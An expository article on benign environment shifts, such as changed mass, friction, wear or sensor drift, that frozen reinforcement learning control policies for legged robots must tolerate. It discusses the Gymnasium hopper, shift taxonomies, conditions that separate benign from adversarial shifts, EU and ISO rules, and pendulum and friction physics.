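# Benign environment shifts that deployed reinforcement learning policies must tolerate

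## Control policies and the parts of an environment that can change

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts it so that later attempts earn more reward. Engineers have used this method to make legged robots walk, to race drones and to turn objects in robot hands. The result is a control policy, a function that turns the robot's sensor readings into motor commands. A policy learns under particular physical conditions, such as a body of a certain mass on a floor with a certain grip, and then has to work under others. Loads, floors and batteries vary without anybody intending harm, and these differences are called benign environment shifts.

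The usual mathematical frame is the Markov decision process. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, builds one from a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, a distribution over starting states and, for every state and action, the probability of each possible next state. Those last probabilities are the dynamics, written p(s′ | s, a): the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The word "Markov" records an assumption, that the present state and action settle these chances and the earlier history adds nothing. A policy π chooses the action, either from the current state alone or, more generally, from everything the agent has observed so far. Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

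R(π, p) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The E stands for an average over the randomness in the start, the policy and the dynamics. The dynamics p sit on the left-hand side beside the policy because a policy has no return of its own; it has one only in a given environment. (A robust Markov decision process, the main subject of Grand-Clément's notes, judges a policy by its worst return over a whole set of possible p.)

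The *Hopper* page in the documentation for Gymnasium, an open-source library of reinforcement learning test problems, describes a simulated one-legged robot that illustrates these terms. The robot is two-dimensional, and three hinges connect its torso, thigh, leg and foot. Its state consists of six positions (the torso's horizontal position, height and tilt, and three joint angles) and their six velocities. Every 0.008 seconds, the policy receives all of these numbers except the horizontal position and returns three torques between −1 and 1, one for each hinge. Each step earns 1 point for staying upright, plus the forward speed in metres per second, minus 0.001 times the sum of the squared torques. An episode lasts at most 1000 steps, or eight seconds, and ends early if the torso sinks below 0.7 metres or tilts by more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees).

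Gymnasium lists a reward threshold of 3800 for this task, which a hopper reaches by averaging roughly 2.8 metres per second for the full eight seconds without falling. A hopper that moves at the same speed but falls after two seconds gets about a quarter of that reward. Evaluations usually report the undiscounted sum of rewards, while training discounts later rewards. *Quantification before Selection* (2022), for example, uses a discount factor γ of 0.99 on the hopper, so a reward 0.8 seconds ahead counts a little over a third as much as an immediate one.

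The hopper is one of eleven tasks on Gymnasium's *MuJoCo* page that run on the physics engine MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact). Work on changed masses and friction repeatedly uses the hopper, the two-dimensional runner HalfCheetah, the two-legged Walker2d, the four-legged Ant and the Humanoid. Even these tasks are not perfectly fixed, because versions of MuJoCo carry out floating-point operations in different orders, which slightly changes the engine's exact behaviour.

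The eleven numbers that the hopper policy observes do not include the body's mass or the foot's grip. These quantities are constants in the dynamics, which can be written as p(s′ | s, a; z), where z is the vector of environment parameters. For the standard hopper, *Quantification before Selection* lists a torso of 3.534 kg, a leg of 2.714 kg, a foot of 5.089 kg, a damping of 1.0 and a foot friction of 2.0. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) adds a thigh of 3.93 kg and lists "world friction" as 1.00. The two papers label friction differently, so halving it in one may not be the same physical change as halving it in the other.

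Researchers also differ over what belongs in z. *EPOpt* (2016) varied the hopper's torso mass, the ground friction, and inertia and damping at the foot. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues, 2019) varied body mass, friction, gravity and a horizontal wind. The benchmark suite *RRLS* (2024) lets users vary world friction and the masses of all four body parts. In each case, z includes only the constants that modellers expect to vary, but other constants can still change on the robot.

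The standard z also does not resemble any particular machine. The simulated foot makes up a third of the body's weight. The real one-legged robot in *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques* (2025) weighs 12.45 kg, with a 0.96 kg foot (under 8% of the total) and a 7.60 kg thigh. A tolerance for, say, 20% more foot mass in simulation does not translate directly to a machine like that.

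### From the simulator to the robot

Training mostly runs in simulation, because a hopper that learns by falling would wreck real hardware and a modern simulator can run thousands of robots at once on a graphics processor. In *Quantification before Selection*, ten parallel workers each run five episodes, an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the weights of the policy's neural network, and the cycle repeats. PPO makes actions more likely when they led to better returns than expected, and limits how much a single update can change the policy. When training stops, engineers often copy the weights to the robot and don't update them again. The policy is then frozen, meaning that it computes the same function whatever the value of z.

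*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) distinguishes the reality gap from the performance gap. The reality gap is how far the simulator's next states and sensor readings diverge from the real ones, averaged over the situations the real robot meets. The performance gap is the absolute difference between one policy's returns in simulation and on the robot, |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|. No simulator closes the reality gap entirely, but a policy that tolerates the difference can still perform about as well on the robot. If a policy scores well in simulation by exploiting an error in the physics, though, even a modest reality gap can greatly reduce its return on the robot. A policy that falls over immediately in both environments has a performance gap near zero, so the gap is informative only alongside the return itself.

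The survey traces the reality gap to many ordinary causes. Motor torque scales with battery voltage, so a draining battery lowers the maximum torque a joint can deliver, and simulators rarely model this. Real feet stick, slip and lift off in ways that simplified contact models miss. Parts wear and develop play. Mass, inertia and friction are hard to measure, and some of them drift afterwards. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) lists similar causes from a single deployment of a dexterous robot hand: noisy estimates of the object's position, motors less ideal than the modelled ones, and objects with mass or friction that training might not have covered, even though it randomized these properties.

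In *Learning to Hop for a Single-Legged Robot with Parallel Mechanism*, Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2025) built a policy for a hopping robot whose foot hangs from three motor-driven chains. They could not simulate this linkage reliably, because in MuJoCo the same joint positions could correspond to more than one foot position. So they trained on a stand-in leg with two rotating joints and a sliding one, converted torques between the two designs during training, and varied the simulated physics at random (domain randomization). The policy then hopped on the real robot without further tuning, at a commanded 0.2 metres per second. It was slightly off balance for the first 1.2 seconds, after which the real torques followed the simulated ones closely. A more common method, which converts joint positions instead of torques, failed to keep the robot up.

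The policy lasted an average of 8.0 seconds over five trials on a 10-degree slope, compared with 3.1 seconds for a controller based on a simplified model of the robot. The runs were short and the hopping was restricted to a plane, but the policy coped with a leg it had never trained on.

### Where a shift can enter

"The environment changed" can mean several things. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, pin it down by writing out the joint probability of everything in one step of interaction: the state s, the observation o, the action a, the next state s′ and the reward r. The chain rule of probability splits this into one factor per variable, each conditional on the variables before it. Two assumptions then shorten the factors. Given the state and the action, the observation has no further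 influence on the next state; and given the next state as well, it has none on the reward. That leaves

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

A separate mechanism generates each factor, and a shift means that at least one mechanism differs between the two situations under comparison. The factor p(s) counts separately only at the start of an episode, since every later state comes out of the dynamics. In the order of the formula, the five parts and an example of each on the hopper are:

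| Part | What might change on a hopper |
|---|---|
| Initial state | Someone sets the robot down leaning forward, where the simulator always started it almost exactly upright |
| Observation | A tilt sensor drifts and reads two degrees when the torso is vertical |
| Policy implementation | The onboard chip rounds the network's numbers more coarsely, and slightly different torques come out |
| Dynamics | The robot carries a heavier load, or lands on a wet floor |
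| Reward | The operator puts a higher price on energy, so the same hops score lower |

Policy implementation covers only the computation that turns an observation into a chosen action. Wibowo and colleagues use *a* to denote the action as the policy chose it, so they assign anything that happens to the action afterwards, including added noise, to the dynamics. Under this division, a worn motor or a battery losing voltage changes the dynamics. Zhao and colleagues had earlier divided the system into sensor, actuator and moving body, placing motor wear with the actuator and changes of mass or friction with the body. Either division works, but anyone comparing robustness results across papers has to check which one each paper uses.

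The line between initial state and dynamics is also a matter of convention. Wibowo and colleagues treat weather and road layout in a driving simulator as part of the initial state, because their state includes the scene and the scene stays fixed after the reset. By the same logic, one could store the hopper's mass in the state as a constant, and a heavier hopper would then be a shift in the initial state. The state usually includes only positions and velocities, while mass and friction are part of z. Wibowo and colleagues follow this convention when they classify an experiment with altered torso mass and friction coefficients as a change of dynamics.

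A new reward formula changes a frozen policy's score but not its behaviour, because the policy does not take the reward as an input.

Sorting changes by the part of the environment they affect is useful because tolerance to changes in one part does not carry over to another. Wibowo and colleagues tabulate results from Robust-Gymnasium, a benchmark by Gu and colleagues, for a HalfCheetah policy trained with PPO without noise. The policy's return was 5751 in the undisturbed task. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 reduced the return to 901 when added to the observations and to 3790 when added to the actions. These results cannot rank the two parts by importance, because the same standard deviation need not mean the same severity for sensor readings as for torques. But they are a good reason to distrust any claim that a policy is "robust" if it doesn't specify which changes the policy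 tolerates.

### When the change happens, and what it looks like

Changes also differ in when they happen. Wibowo and colleagues distinguish changes between training and use ("out-of-distribution generalization"), changes during ongoing interaction ("non-stationarity"), and combinations of the two. If a hopping robot is built heavier than the model used in training, its dynamics change between training and use. If it then crosses from carpet to tile, they change during use as well. Not all variation over time is a shift. When obstacles move one cell per step under a fixed rule, every scene is different but the dynamics stay the same. The dynamics would change if the obstacles began moving randomly instead.

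Zhao and colleagues' simulator redraws noise at every step but draws some parameters once and holds them for the whole trial. Extra mass lasts the whole trial, so it biases every hop in the same way, whereas step-by-step noise partly averages out.

A frozen policy cannot learn from changes in its environment, but it may still react to them. The policy of Zhang and colleagues takes the last five observations as input, covering about a tenth of a second, and estimates the robot's velocity from them, so its torques depend on how the body has just been moving. In simulation, with its weights unchanged, it recovered from a sudden push of 0.4 metres per second in about two seconds.

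The effects an engineer observes are distinct from the source and timing of a change. After a shift, the hopper may pass through postures it never met in training, and its return may drop. These effects do not identify their cause, since a slick floor and a miscalibrated sensor can both lead to a fall. Sometimes the effect is invisible at first. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of an agent that begins 70% of its episodes on the left, with a camera that reports the side correctly. Later, only 30% of episodes begin there, and the camera image is flipped so that right looks like left. "Left" still appears 70% of the time, although two mechanisms have changed, and the agent has to move before its mirrored motion can reveal the change. How to infer an unknown source from its effects remains an open problem.

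The same separation clarifies what counts as a shift when a policy learns from logged data. Suppose an engineer trains a policy from a fixed log of an older controller's hops, with no new trials (offline reinforcement learning). The new policy may lean further forward than the old one ever did and reach states that the log barely covers. Its learned estimates are poor there, so it may fall. Some papers call this mismatch a distributional shift, but by the definition of Wibowo and colleagues, nothing in the environment has shifted. The hopper's mass, the floor's friction, and every other mechanism in the factorization are unchanged, and only the learned weights differ from those of the older controller. A shift would require a change in the environment, such as a new floor installed between logging and use. Training in a simulator with the wrong friction does involve a shift, because the policy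 trains under one set of dynamics and then acts under another.

Within a step, mass and friction directly affect only the dynamics, p(s′ | s, a; z). A heavier torso or a slicker floor changes what a given torque does to the body, but not the sensors, the reward formula or the policy's arithmetic. Tolerance to such shifts therefore depends mainly on how far z can change before the torques the policy learned stop working.

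## What makes a shift benign

No policy can cope with every possible value of z, so someone has to decide which changes a policy should tolerate. Stanton, Fakoor and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment* that policies must accommodate "realistic, benign environment shifts" before anyone can deploy them in the wild. They used the phrase once, in the discussion at the end of the short workshop paper, and did not define it.

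The paper studies changes "likely to naturally occur", as opposed to changes designed to harm the agent. Its tests multiply all of a simulated robot's friction coefficients, or all of its body masses, by a constant. The paper explains changed friction as contacts gradually wearing smooth, and changed mass as a change in gravity, for a robot sent to another planet or into the sea. The gravity explanation fits only loosely, because doubling a body's mass makes it both twice as heavy and twice as hard to accelerate, whereas stronger gravity would only make it heavier. Extra cargo spread over the body would be a closer match.

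Stanton and colleagues also wrote that a dynamics shift allows "an adversary (or nature)" to alter the probabilities of the next state. An adversary pouring out a bucket of water can alter them in exactly the same way as rain. We therefore cannot tell from the numbers in z whether a shift is benign, and a definition has to include where the change came from.

### Four conditions

Take a policy π that trained under parameters z₀ and now acts under z, in a particular place of use. The shift from z₀ to z is benign if it meets four conditions:

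1. No selection: neither a person nor a search procedure picked z for its effect on π.
2. Plausibility: z is a value that the place of use could well produce.
3. Same task: the reward function and the standard of success are what they were in training.
4. Achievability: some policy with the same sensors and motors could still do the task under z.

Stanton and colleagues state the "no selection" and "plausibility" conditions in nearly those words. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024), which sets out a method for arguing that an AI-based autonomous system is safe, likewise separates malicious attacks from naturally occurring variations, which arise from changes in the operating environment or in the system itself. The "same task" and "achievability" conditions are inferences from the literature. Stanton and colleagues rescale mass and friction but leave the reward unchanged, which suggests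 the same-task condition. They hint at achievability only in an appendix, where they mention environments in which all methods fail.

A change is selected when its effect on the policy helps explain why it happened instead of another change. One test is whether the change would still have happened if it had been harmless. Rain would have fallen on the floor whether or not it made the robot slip, but a saboteur would have tried something else if wetting the floor had no effect. An engineer who searches a range of friction values for the one at which the robot falls has also selected that value, so it is an adversarial perturbation even though the engineer wants to make the robot safer. A sales team that picks the one floor on which the robot looks good has selected that floor. Although this choice harms no one, the demonstration is no better a guide to how the robot performs on ordinary floors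 than the engineer's worst case.

Whether a shift is plausible depends on where the policy is deployed. Ice is routine for a delivery robot in Oslo in January but bizarre in a heated warehouse, and lunar gravity is plausible only for a robot going to the Moon. Safety engineers call the conditions in which a system ought to work its operational design domain, and *Landscape of AI safety concerns* ties its robustness goal to the conditions specified there. Such a list is better treated as an engineer's best guess at what the place can produce than as the definition of plausibility, which would then exclude every hazard the engineer forgot. Stanton and colleagues point out that nobody can accurately specify most real shifts during training, and they wanted policies to tolerate those as well. There is also no exact point at which a shift becomes too rare to be plausible. A floor may become dangerously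 slick once a week or once in ten years, and whether that is too rare to count depends partly on how bad the fall would be.

A shift is benign only if the task stays the same, which means that the rule for awarding reward does not change. If a hopper with a frozen policy scores lower only because the reward function now penalizes energy use more heavily, the drop does not show a lack of tolerance. Similarly, if an operator wants a walking robot to jump, the policy fails because it never learned to jump. The maximum achievable reward can change without changing the task. For example, a hopper with a heavier torso may be unable to regain its old speed under any controller, but its task is still the same.

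In symbols, with p_z for the dynamics under z, achievability requires

max over π′ of R(π′, p_z) ≥ R_min

where π′ ranges over all policies that use the same sensors and motors, and R_min is the lowest return that the users would accept. The condition is there because it makes no sense to say that a policy must tolerate something if no policy could.

Physics sometimes determines whether a shift meets the achievability condition. To avoid sliding down a slope of angle θ, a robot needs a friction coefficient of at least tan θ between foot and surface. This also applies to a hopping robot, because gravity pulls it downhill even while it is in the air. Over time, its foot has to supply the same average push up the slope, and friction limits that push to the friction coefficient times the force pressing the foot into the ground. On a 10-degree slope, like the one Zhang and colleagues used for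 their hopping robot, the minimum coefficient is about 0.18. Wet ice can have a lower coefficient than that, in which case the robot slides whatever controller it uses. Ice is therefore a benign shift on flat ground in a cold country but fails the achievability condition on a steep enough ramp.

Where no such calculation exists, engineers have to rely on experiments. If every known training method fails under z, that is weak evidence that no policy can succeed, because a better method may be found later.

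Achievability also does not guarantee that a single policy can tolerate every benign shift, because π′ can be a specialist trained for one value of z. Suppose one specialist does well on a sticky floor and another on a slick one, and the two floors require different torques. A single frozen policy that cannot sense which floor it is on may do badly on at least one of them. Both floors are benign shifts for that policy, but it may be impossible to build one policy that tolerates both.

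### Benign in origin, not in effect

"Benign" describes only how a shift came about and the limits set by the other conditions, not how mild its effects are. A patch of ice at the top of a staircase can be a benign shift even if it wrecks the robot and injures anyone standing below. The size of the drop in return therefore doesn't determine whether a shift is benign or adversarial.

A shift's origin is only loosely related to its effect, as attacks on a robot's mass distribution show. In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022) changed the masses and inertias of simulated robots by at most 10% to try to drive a trained policy into a state the attacker chose, such as a toppled hopper. They compared a learned search for harmful changes with random proposals under the same limit, measuring the robot's final distance from the target state. On the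 hopper, the distance was 0.0017 with the learned search and 1.89 with random proposals. On HalfCheetah, the distances were 5.76 and 7.91. In a driving simulator, where the attack changed road friction and bumps, they were 22.75 and 25.02.

So deliberate selection made a very large difference on one robot and a modest one in the other two cases. These numbers are distances to a target and don't measure the loss of return. The random proposals are also an imperfect substitute for natural variation, because the random search, too, checks its proposals against the target.

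The hopper result also shows that a shift can be adversarial even when each individual change is plausible, because an attacker chose the combination. Pan and colleagues list twenty mass and inertia values for the hopper. A new battery or a loose factory tolerance could easily shift any one of them by 10%, but the particular combination that steers the robot to the attacker's target would hardly ever occur by accident. If it did, the hopper would move in exactly the same way, but the shift would be benign because no one chose it. Pan and colleagues regard attacks on the dynamics as potentially a more realistic risk than attacks on observations, because the attacker needs no access to the policy's software.

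### Hard cases

If a careless worker and a saboteur, on different days, strap the same heavy box to the same spot on a robot's left side, the values in z are equal, and so is the robot's chance of falling. The worker's box is a benign shift and the saboteur's is an adversarial perturbation, but no measurement on the robot could distinguish them. A policy that can carry the box can do so whoever attached it, so the difference matters only for later boxes. Careless workers will put those in all sorts of places, many of them harmless, while a saboteur who sees the robot cope will look for a worse spot.

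The label also affects what a safety engineer has to prove. In the worked example in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, which concerns a track detector, the engineers may argue that attacks are not relevant to the use case, provided that a team with the right expertise approves the argument. They still have to show that the detector copes with the difficult conditions specified for its domain. (The paper calls these "adversarial conditions", although they are the natural ones, so the vocabulary is no safe guide to which kind of shift an author has in mind.)

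Motives can make a shift harder to classify. A worker who always loads the robot's left side because it is nearer the door is only careless. But if the worker does this to get a break, having noticed that a lopsided robot stops for ten minutes, the uneven load is a selected change.

A push from a passer-by raises the same question of whether someone chose the disturbance for its effect. Somebody who shoves the robot to see it fall did, but somebody who walks into it while reading a phone did not, and such bumps are plausible on a busy pavement. If the training simulator already included random shoves of that strength and frequency, neither push need count as a shift, unless the deliberate shove is better aimed than the simulated ones, as it may be.

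A passer-by can defeat a policy without touching the robot. *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) distinguishes naturally occurring shifts from malicious attacks and describes an attacker who cannot access the victim's sensors or software but controls a second simulated humanoid in the same scene. In a penalty shootout and a game where the victim must run past a blocker, the attacker's humanoid learned to beat most victims by flailing on the ground, without standing up or making contact. Victims became far more robust to these attacks when the experimenters replaced their view of the opponent with a fixed, ordinary one, so the sight of the strange posture had been causing the bad actions. A pedestrian who trips might sprawl the same way, which would be benign, but the posture in the experiment was an attack because training had picked it for its effect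 on the victim.

Wear that a policy causes by its own movements is benign. A hopper that scuffs its foot at every landing wears the sole smooth, and a gentler policy would have kept its grip for longer. This wear passes the selection test because the falls that a smooth sole will later cause do not make the rubber wear faster. A definition that required benign shifts to be statistically independent of the policy would wrongly exclude it, since Stanton and colleagues name worn contacts as one of their natural shifts. Because the wear depends on the policy, two policies in the same building can face different shifts, and an engineer who tests a new policy only on soles that the old policy wore down may miss the wear that the new one will cause.

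A broken motor also changes the dynamics. Motors break in ordinary use, nobody chooses when, and the task stays the same, so whether the shift is benign depends on whether the robot can still do the task. A four-legged robot with one failed joint may be able to limp to its destination, but a one-legged hopper that loses its knee probably cannot hop under any controller. The same fault would then be benign for the first robot but not for the second. A weakened motor is an easier case, similar to a modest increase in the robot's weight.

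Some loads are too heavy for any controller to carry because the motors cannot supply enough torque. If a worker adds such a load by mistake, the shift fails the achievability condition but is not an attack, so some shifts are neither benign nor adversarial. More training won't help the policy carry the load. The operator needs stronger motors or a weight limit that people respect. The operator could also train a policy to make the robot sit down gently when overloaded. That is a different task with a different reward, and the same load can be a benign shift for that policy.

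### How law and engineering standards draw the line

Lawmakers and standards bodies also separate accidents from attacks, but they don't all draw the boundary in the same place. In the European Union's AI Act, Article 15 sets the relevant rule for "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 4 requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment. It specifically mentions interaction with people, which seems to cover the careless worker. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities.

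The words "as possible" partly express the achievability condition. Paragraph 5 has no such qualifier, although it does require technical solutions appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) interpret both robustness and cybersecurity as requiring resilience against disruptions of performance. On that reading, the two differ in the source of the disruption, much as benign and adversarial shifts do.

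Some cases do not fit clearly under either paragraph. Ice on a path in January is not obviously an error, a fault or an inconsistency, and a saboteur who works for the company that runs the robot may not be an unauthorised third party. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the duty more broadly, as covering deliberate attempts by "users or third parties". It uses "robustness" for resistance to such attempts and discusses non-adversarial robustness separately, whereas Article 15 uses the word in the paragraph on errors and faults. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) concludes that the Act's definition of robustness and the related provisions are still not specific enough, even with technical standards in preparation.

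Article 15 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left the article's wording unchanged but postponed the high-risk rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that these dates do not depend on when the technical standards appear.

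The same regulation also removed machinery, which includes many robots, from the direct scope of Article 15. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation itself starts to apply on 20 January 2027, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document.

Road-vehicle engineers have separate standards for different causes of harm. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022), covers vehicles that are free of faults but whose functions fall short. ISO lists a lack of robustness to diverse environmental conditions among these shortfalls and considers it especially relevant to machine learning. The standard also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for instance by a driver who stops paying attention.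 It excludes cybersecurity threats, electrical and electronic faults (covered by the ISO 26262 series) and deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use, which ISO calls "feature abuse". ISO has marked the standard for revision.

ISO and SAE International's *ISO/SAE 21434:2021* (2021) covers attacks, which it defines as a "set of deliberate actions to realize a threat scenario". It expresses risk through an attack's feasibility and impact, whereas the AI Act, as *Lost in Vagueness* summarizes it, combines the probability of harm with its severity. Probability suits causes such as ice, because an engineer can ask how often a road freezes. A thief's next move has no comparable frequency, so it is more useful to ask how easy the attack would be.

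Neither vehicle standard governs legged robots, but their categories carry over by analogy:

| Case | Under the four conditions | Under Article 15, where it applies | Under the vehicle standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice on the ground | Benign, if plausible there and some controller could cope | Paragraph 4, on a generous reading | ISO 21448, with others for particular effects |
| Heavy load from a careless worker | Benign, if the motors can carry it | Paragraph 4 | ISO 21448, as foreseeable misuse, and ISO 26262 |
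| The same load from a saboteur | Adversarial | Paragraph 5, if the saboteur is an unauthorised third party and the load exploits a vulnerability | Possibly none |
| Broken motor | Benign, if the robot can still do the task | Paragraph 4 | ISO 26262, if the fault is electrical or electronic |

If a saboteur bolts scrap iron to a chassis, the added load may fall outside both ISO 21448, which excludes deliberate abuse, and ISO/SAE 21434, which covers electrical and electronic systems. The saboteur can add the load without touching any electronics.

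The vehicle standards also separate the broken motor from the ice, which the four conditions put in the same class. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and covers faults that make the vehicle deviate from it, whereas ISO 21448 covers functions that are inadequate even without a fault. The standards treat these problems separately because they require different measures. The distinction matters less for a frozen policy, because a failing motor and an icy floor both change the dynamics.

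## How changes in mass and friction act on a trained policy

An inverted pendulum shows how extra mass affects a policy. A 1 kg weight sits on top of a light 1 m rod hinged at the bottom, and a motor at the hinge applies torque. Gravity tips the weight over with a torque of m·g·l·sin θ, where m is the mass, g is 9.81 m/s², l is the length of the rod and θ is the lean from upright in radians. In this example, the trained policy responds with 15 N·m per radian of lean, plus damping of 4 N·m per radian per second of speed. A neural network doesn't store a number like 15, but the rate at which its torque changes with lean near upright has the same effect.

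For small leans, sin θ is almost equal to θ, and the motion follows

m·l²·θ″ = −(15 − m·g·l)·θ − 4·θ′

where θ′ is the speed of the lean and θ″ its acceleration. The bracket is the part of the policy's correction that remains after it has cancelled gravity. At 1 kg, gravity uses up 9.81 of the 15, and the remaining 5.19 pulls the rod upright. Gravity's share grows with the mass while the 15 stays put, so the bracket reaches zero at 15/9.81, or about 1.53 kg. Above that, upright is no longer stable, and the slightest lean grows. (At 1.6 kg, a motor with unlimited torque would let the rod sag to about 30 degrees and hold it there, because sin θ grows more slowly than θ.)

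The policy gets worse well before the mass reaches 1.53 kg. A small lean takes 0.7 seconds to halve at 1 kg, 2.3 seconds at 1.4 kg, and about ten seconds at 1.5 kg. The added mass also makes the pendulum easier to push aside. A steady torque of 0.2 N·m tilts the rod by 2 degrees at 1 kg and by almost 9 degrees at 1.4 kg.

### When no policy could have coped

Real motors have limits, so suppose this one can exert at most 5 N·m of torque. If the rod starts at rest at an angle where gravity's torque exceeds 5 N·m, it leans further whatever the motor does. The largest recoverable lean is therefore the angle θ at which m·g·l·sin θ equals 5 N·m. This assumes a floor that stops the rod from swinging round underneath and up the other side.

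| Mass | Left of the policy's 15 N·m per radian | Time for a small lean to halve | Largest lean from which any policy can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 kg | 5.2 | 0.7 s | 31° |
| 1.2 kg | 3.2 | 1.0 s | 25° |
| 1.4 kg | 1.3 | 2.3 s | 21° |
| 1.5 kg | 0.3 | 10 s | 20° |
| 2.0 kg | −4.6 | never, it grows | 15° |

The middle columns describe one policy, whereas the last column depends only on the body and the motor. At 2 kg and a lean of 5 degrees, gravity exerts a torque of 1.7 N·m and the policy applies only 1.3 N·m. The rod falls because of the policy, since the motor could have supplied 5 N·m. From 20 degrees, gravity exerts 6.7 N·m, more than the motor can supply, so no policy could keep the rod up. The 20-degree start therefore fails the achievability condition introduced earlier for benign shifts. If an engineer ran every 2 kg trial from 20 degrees, every policy would fail and the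 trials would not show which was better.

A policy with 30 N·m per radian and suitable damping would stay stable with a rod of up to about 3 kg, under the same 5 N·m cap. Training at 1 kg does little to favour this policy, since both policies keep a 1 kg rod upright, and a reward that penalises torque may favour the softer one. An error in the tilt sensor also produces twice as much unwanted torque with the stiffer policy, a drawback that doesn't appear in a simulation with perfect sensors.

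Mass also affects the timing of a robot that leaves the ground. Suppose a hopper's leg pushes down with three times the body's weight for a fixed time, giving a net upward acceleration of 2g. If the body becomes 20% heavier and the push stays the same, the force is only 2.5 times the new weight, and the net acceleration drops to 1.5g. The hopper takes off 25% slower, rises 44% less and spends 25% less time in the air, so its leg may still be swinging forward when the foot comes down.

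### Grip has a threshold

Friction works differently, because it enters the dynamics as a limit. In Coulomb's approximation, the ground can push sideways on a foot with at most μ times the load N that presses the foot down:

|sideways force| ≤ μ · N

While the foot stays planted, the sideways force is whatever the motion requires, and the value of μ makes no difference to it.

Suppose a gait needs a sideways force that peaks at half the load. For a light leg that pushes along its own length, this means a slant of at most 27 degrees from the vertical. If the friction coefficient μ falls from 0.8 to 0.6, every step stays the same, and so does the return. At 0.45, the foot slips when the gait needs the most sideways force. Tests at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 would all show the same return and give no warning of this.

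A small shortfall in friction can start a slip that keeps growing. Gymnasium's simulated hopper weighs about 150 N. If it pushes off with twice its weight, the load is 300 N and the gait needs up to 150 N of sideways force, but a floor with μ = 0.45 supplies only 135 N. If the leg keeps pushing as before, the remaining 15 N accelerates the 5 kg foot backwards, and it slides about 1.5 cm in a tenth of a second. The leg now slants more, so it needs a higher ratio of sideways force to load, which makes the foot slip further.

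Grip also depends on the load on the foot. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) describes a trained opponent that could push on a hopper's foot. While the foot was on the ground, the opponent pushed against gravity, which reduces the load and therefore the friction without changing the friction coefficient μ. Extra mass spread over the whole body raises the load and the required sideways force by the same proportion, so a heavier robot that makes the same movements is no more likely to slip.

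How much grip a learned gait needs depends on the friction available during training. The hopper's foot has a friction coefficient of 2.0, enough to keep it from slipping when the leg leans 63 degrees from vertical, and the reward has no term for keeping grip in reserve. A policy trained this way may come to depend on more friction than most real floors provide.

More friction can make a robot fall too. The sideways force on a sliding foot equals μ·N, so it increases with μ. If a toe grazes the floor while swinging forward, friction pulls it backwards, well below the robot's centre of mass, and pitches the body forwards. Raising μ from 0.6 to 0.9 makes this force 50% stronger for the same load, or stops the toe altogether. Similarly, a policy may have learned to land with a short skid that slows the robot. On a floor with more friction, the foot stops abruptly and the body topples over it.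 Pinto and colleagues describe high friction as extra forces at the contact points that oppose the motion, which fits a sliding foot better than a planted one.

Changing the friction coefficient μ does not affect a gait that never slides, as long as μ stays above the minimum the gait needs to avoid slipping. A gait that includes some sliding is affected by both increases and decreases in μ. Pinto and colleagues' ordinary policies, trained with the standard friction values, earned much less reward when friction at test time differed from training. This suggests that at least some of them either had little more friction than they needed to avoid slipping or relied on sliding.

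### How small errors grow

A policy's torques decide which state comes next, and the next state decides the next torques. In such a closed loop, an error caused by a shift doesn't stay where it arose. A simplified model follows a single error δ, say the difference in tilt between the shifted robot and the nominal one:

δ(next step) = ρ·δ(this step) + ε

Here ε is the new error that the shift adds at each step, and ρ is the factor by which the robot and its policy together shrink or enlarge the existing error. For example, ε might be 0.001 radians, less than a tenth of a degree. If ρ is 0.95, corrections hold the total at ε/(1 − ρ), or 0.02 radians, for as long as the robot runs. If ρ is 1.02, the error passes 0.2 radians after 82 steps. On the hopper, an episode ends at that tilt, and 82 steps take about 0.65 seconds.

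A shift can change both numbers. On the pendulum, extra mass raises ρ directly, and ρ exceeds 1 at 1.53 kg. ρ can also be large because of how the policy was trained. A policy learns corrections for the states it visits, and by the end of training those are mostly the states of its usual gait. The code reproduced in *2020 01 12 Mujoco* (2020), a personal guide to these test problems, starts each Walker2d episode with every position and velocity within 0.005 of the same standing pose (0.3 degrees for a joint angle). Random exploration during training adds some variety, but a fall ends the episode. The hopper's episode is over by the time it tilts 0.3 radians, so its policy never practises recovering from that angle.

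In unfamiliar states, the network still outputs torques, but it hasn't been trained to output good ones there. They may happen to help, and the robot then returns to its usual gait. Often they don't, the next state is even less familiar, and ρ is effectively above 1. The observations can also become less accurate. The same code clips the hopper's velocity readings at ±10, so the policy receives the same reading for a joint turning at 15 radians per second as for one turning at 10.

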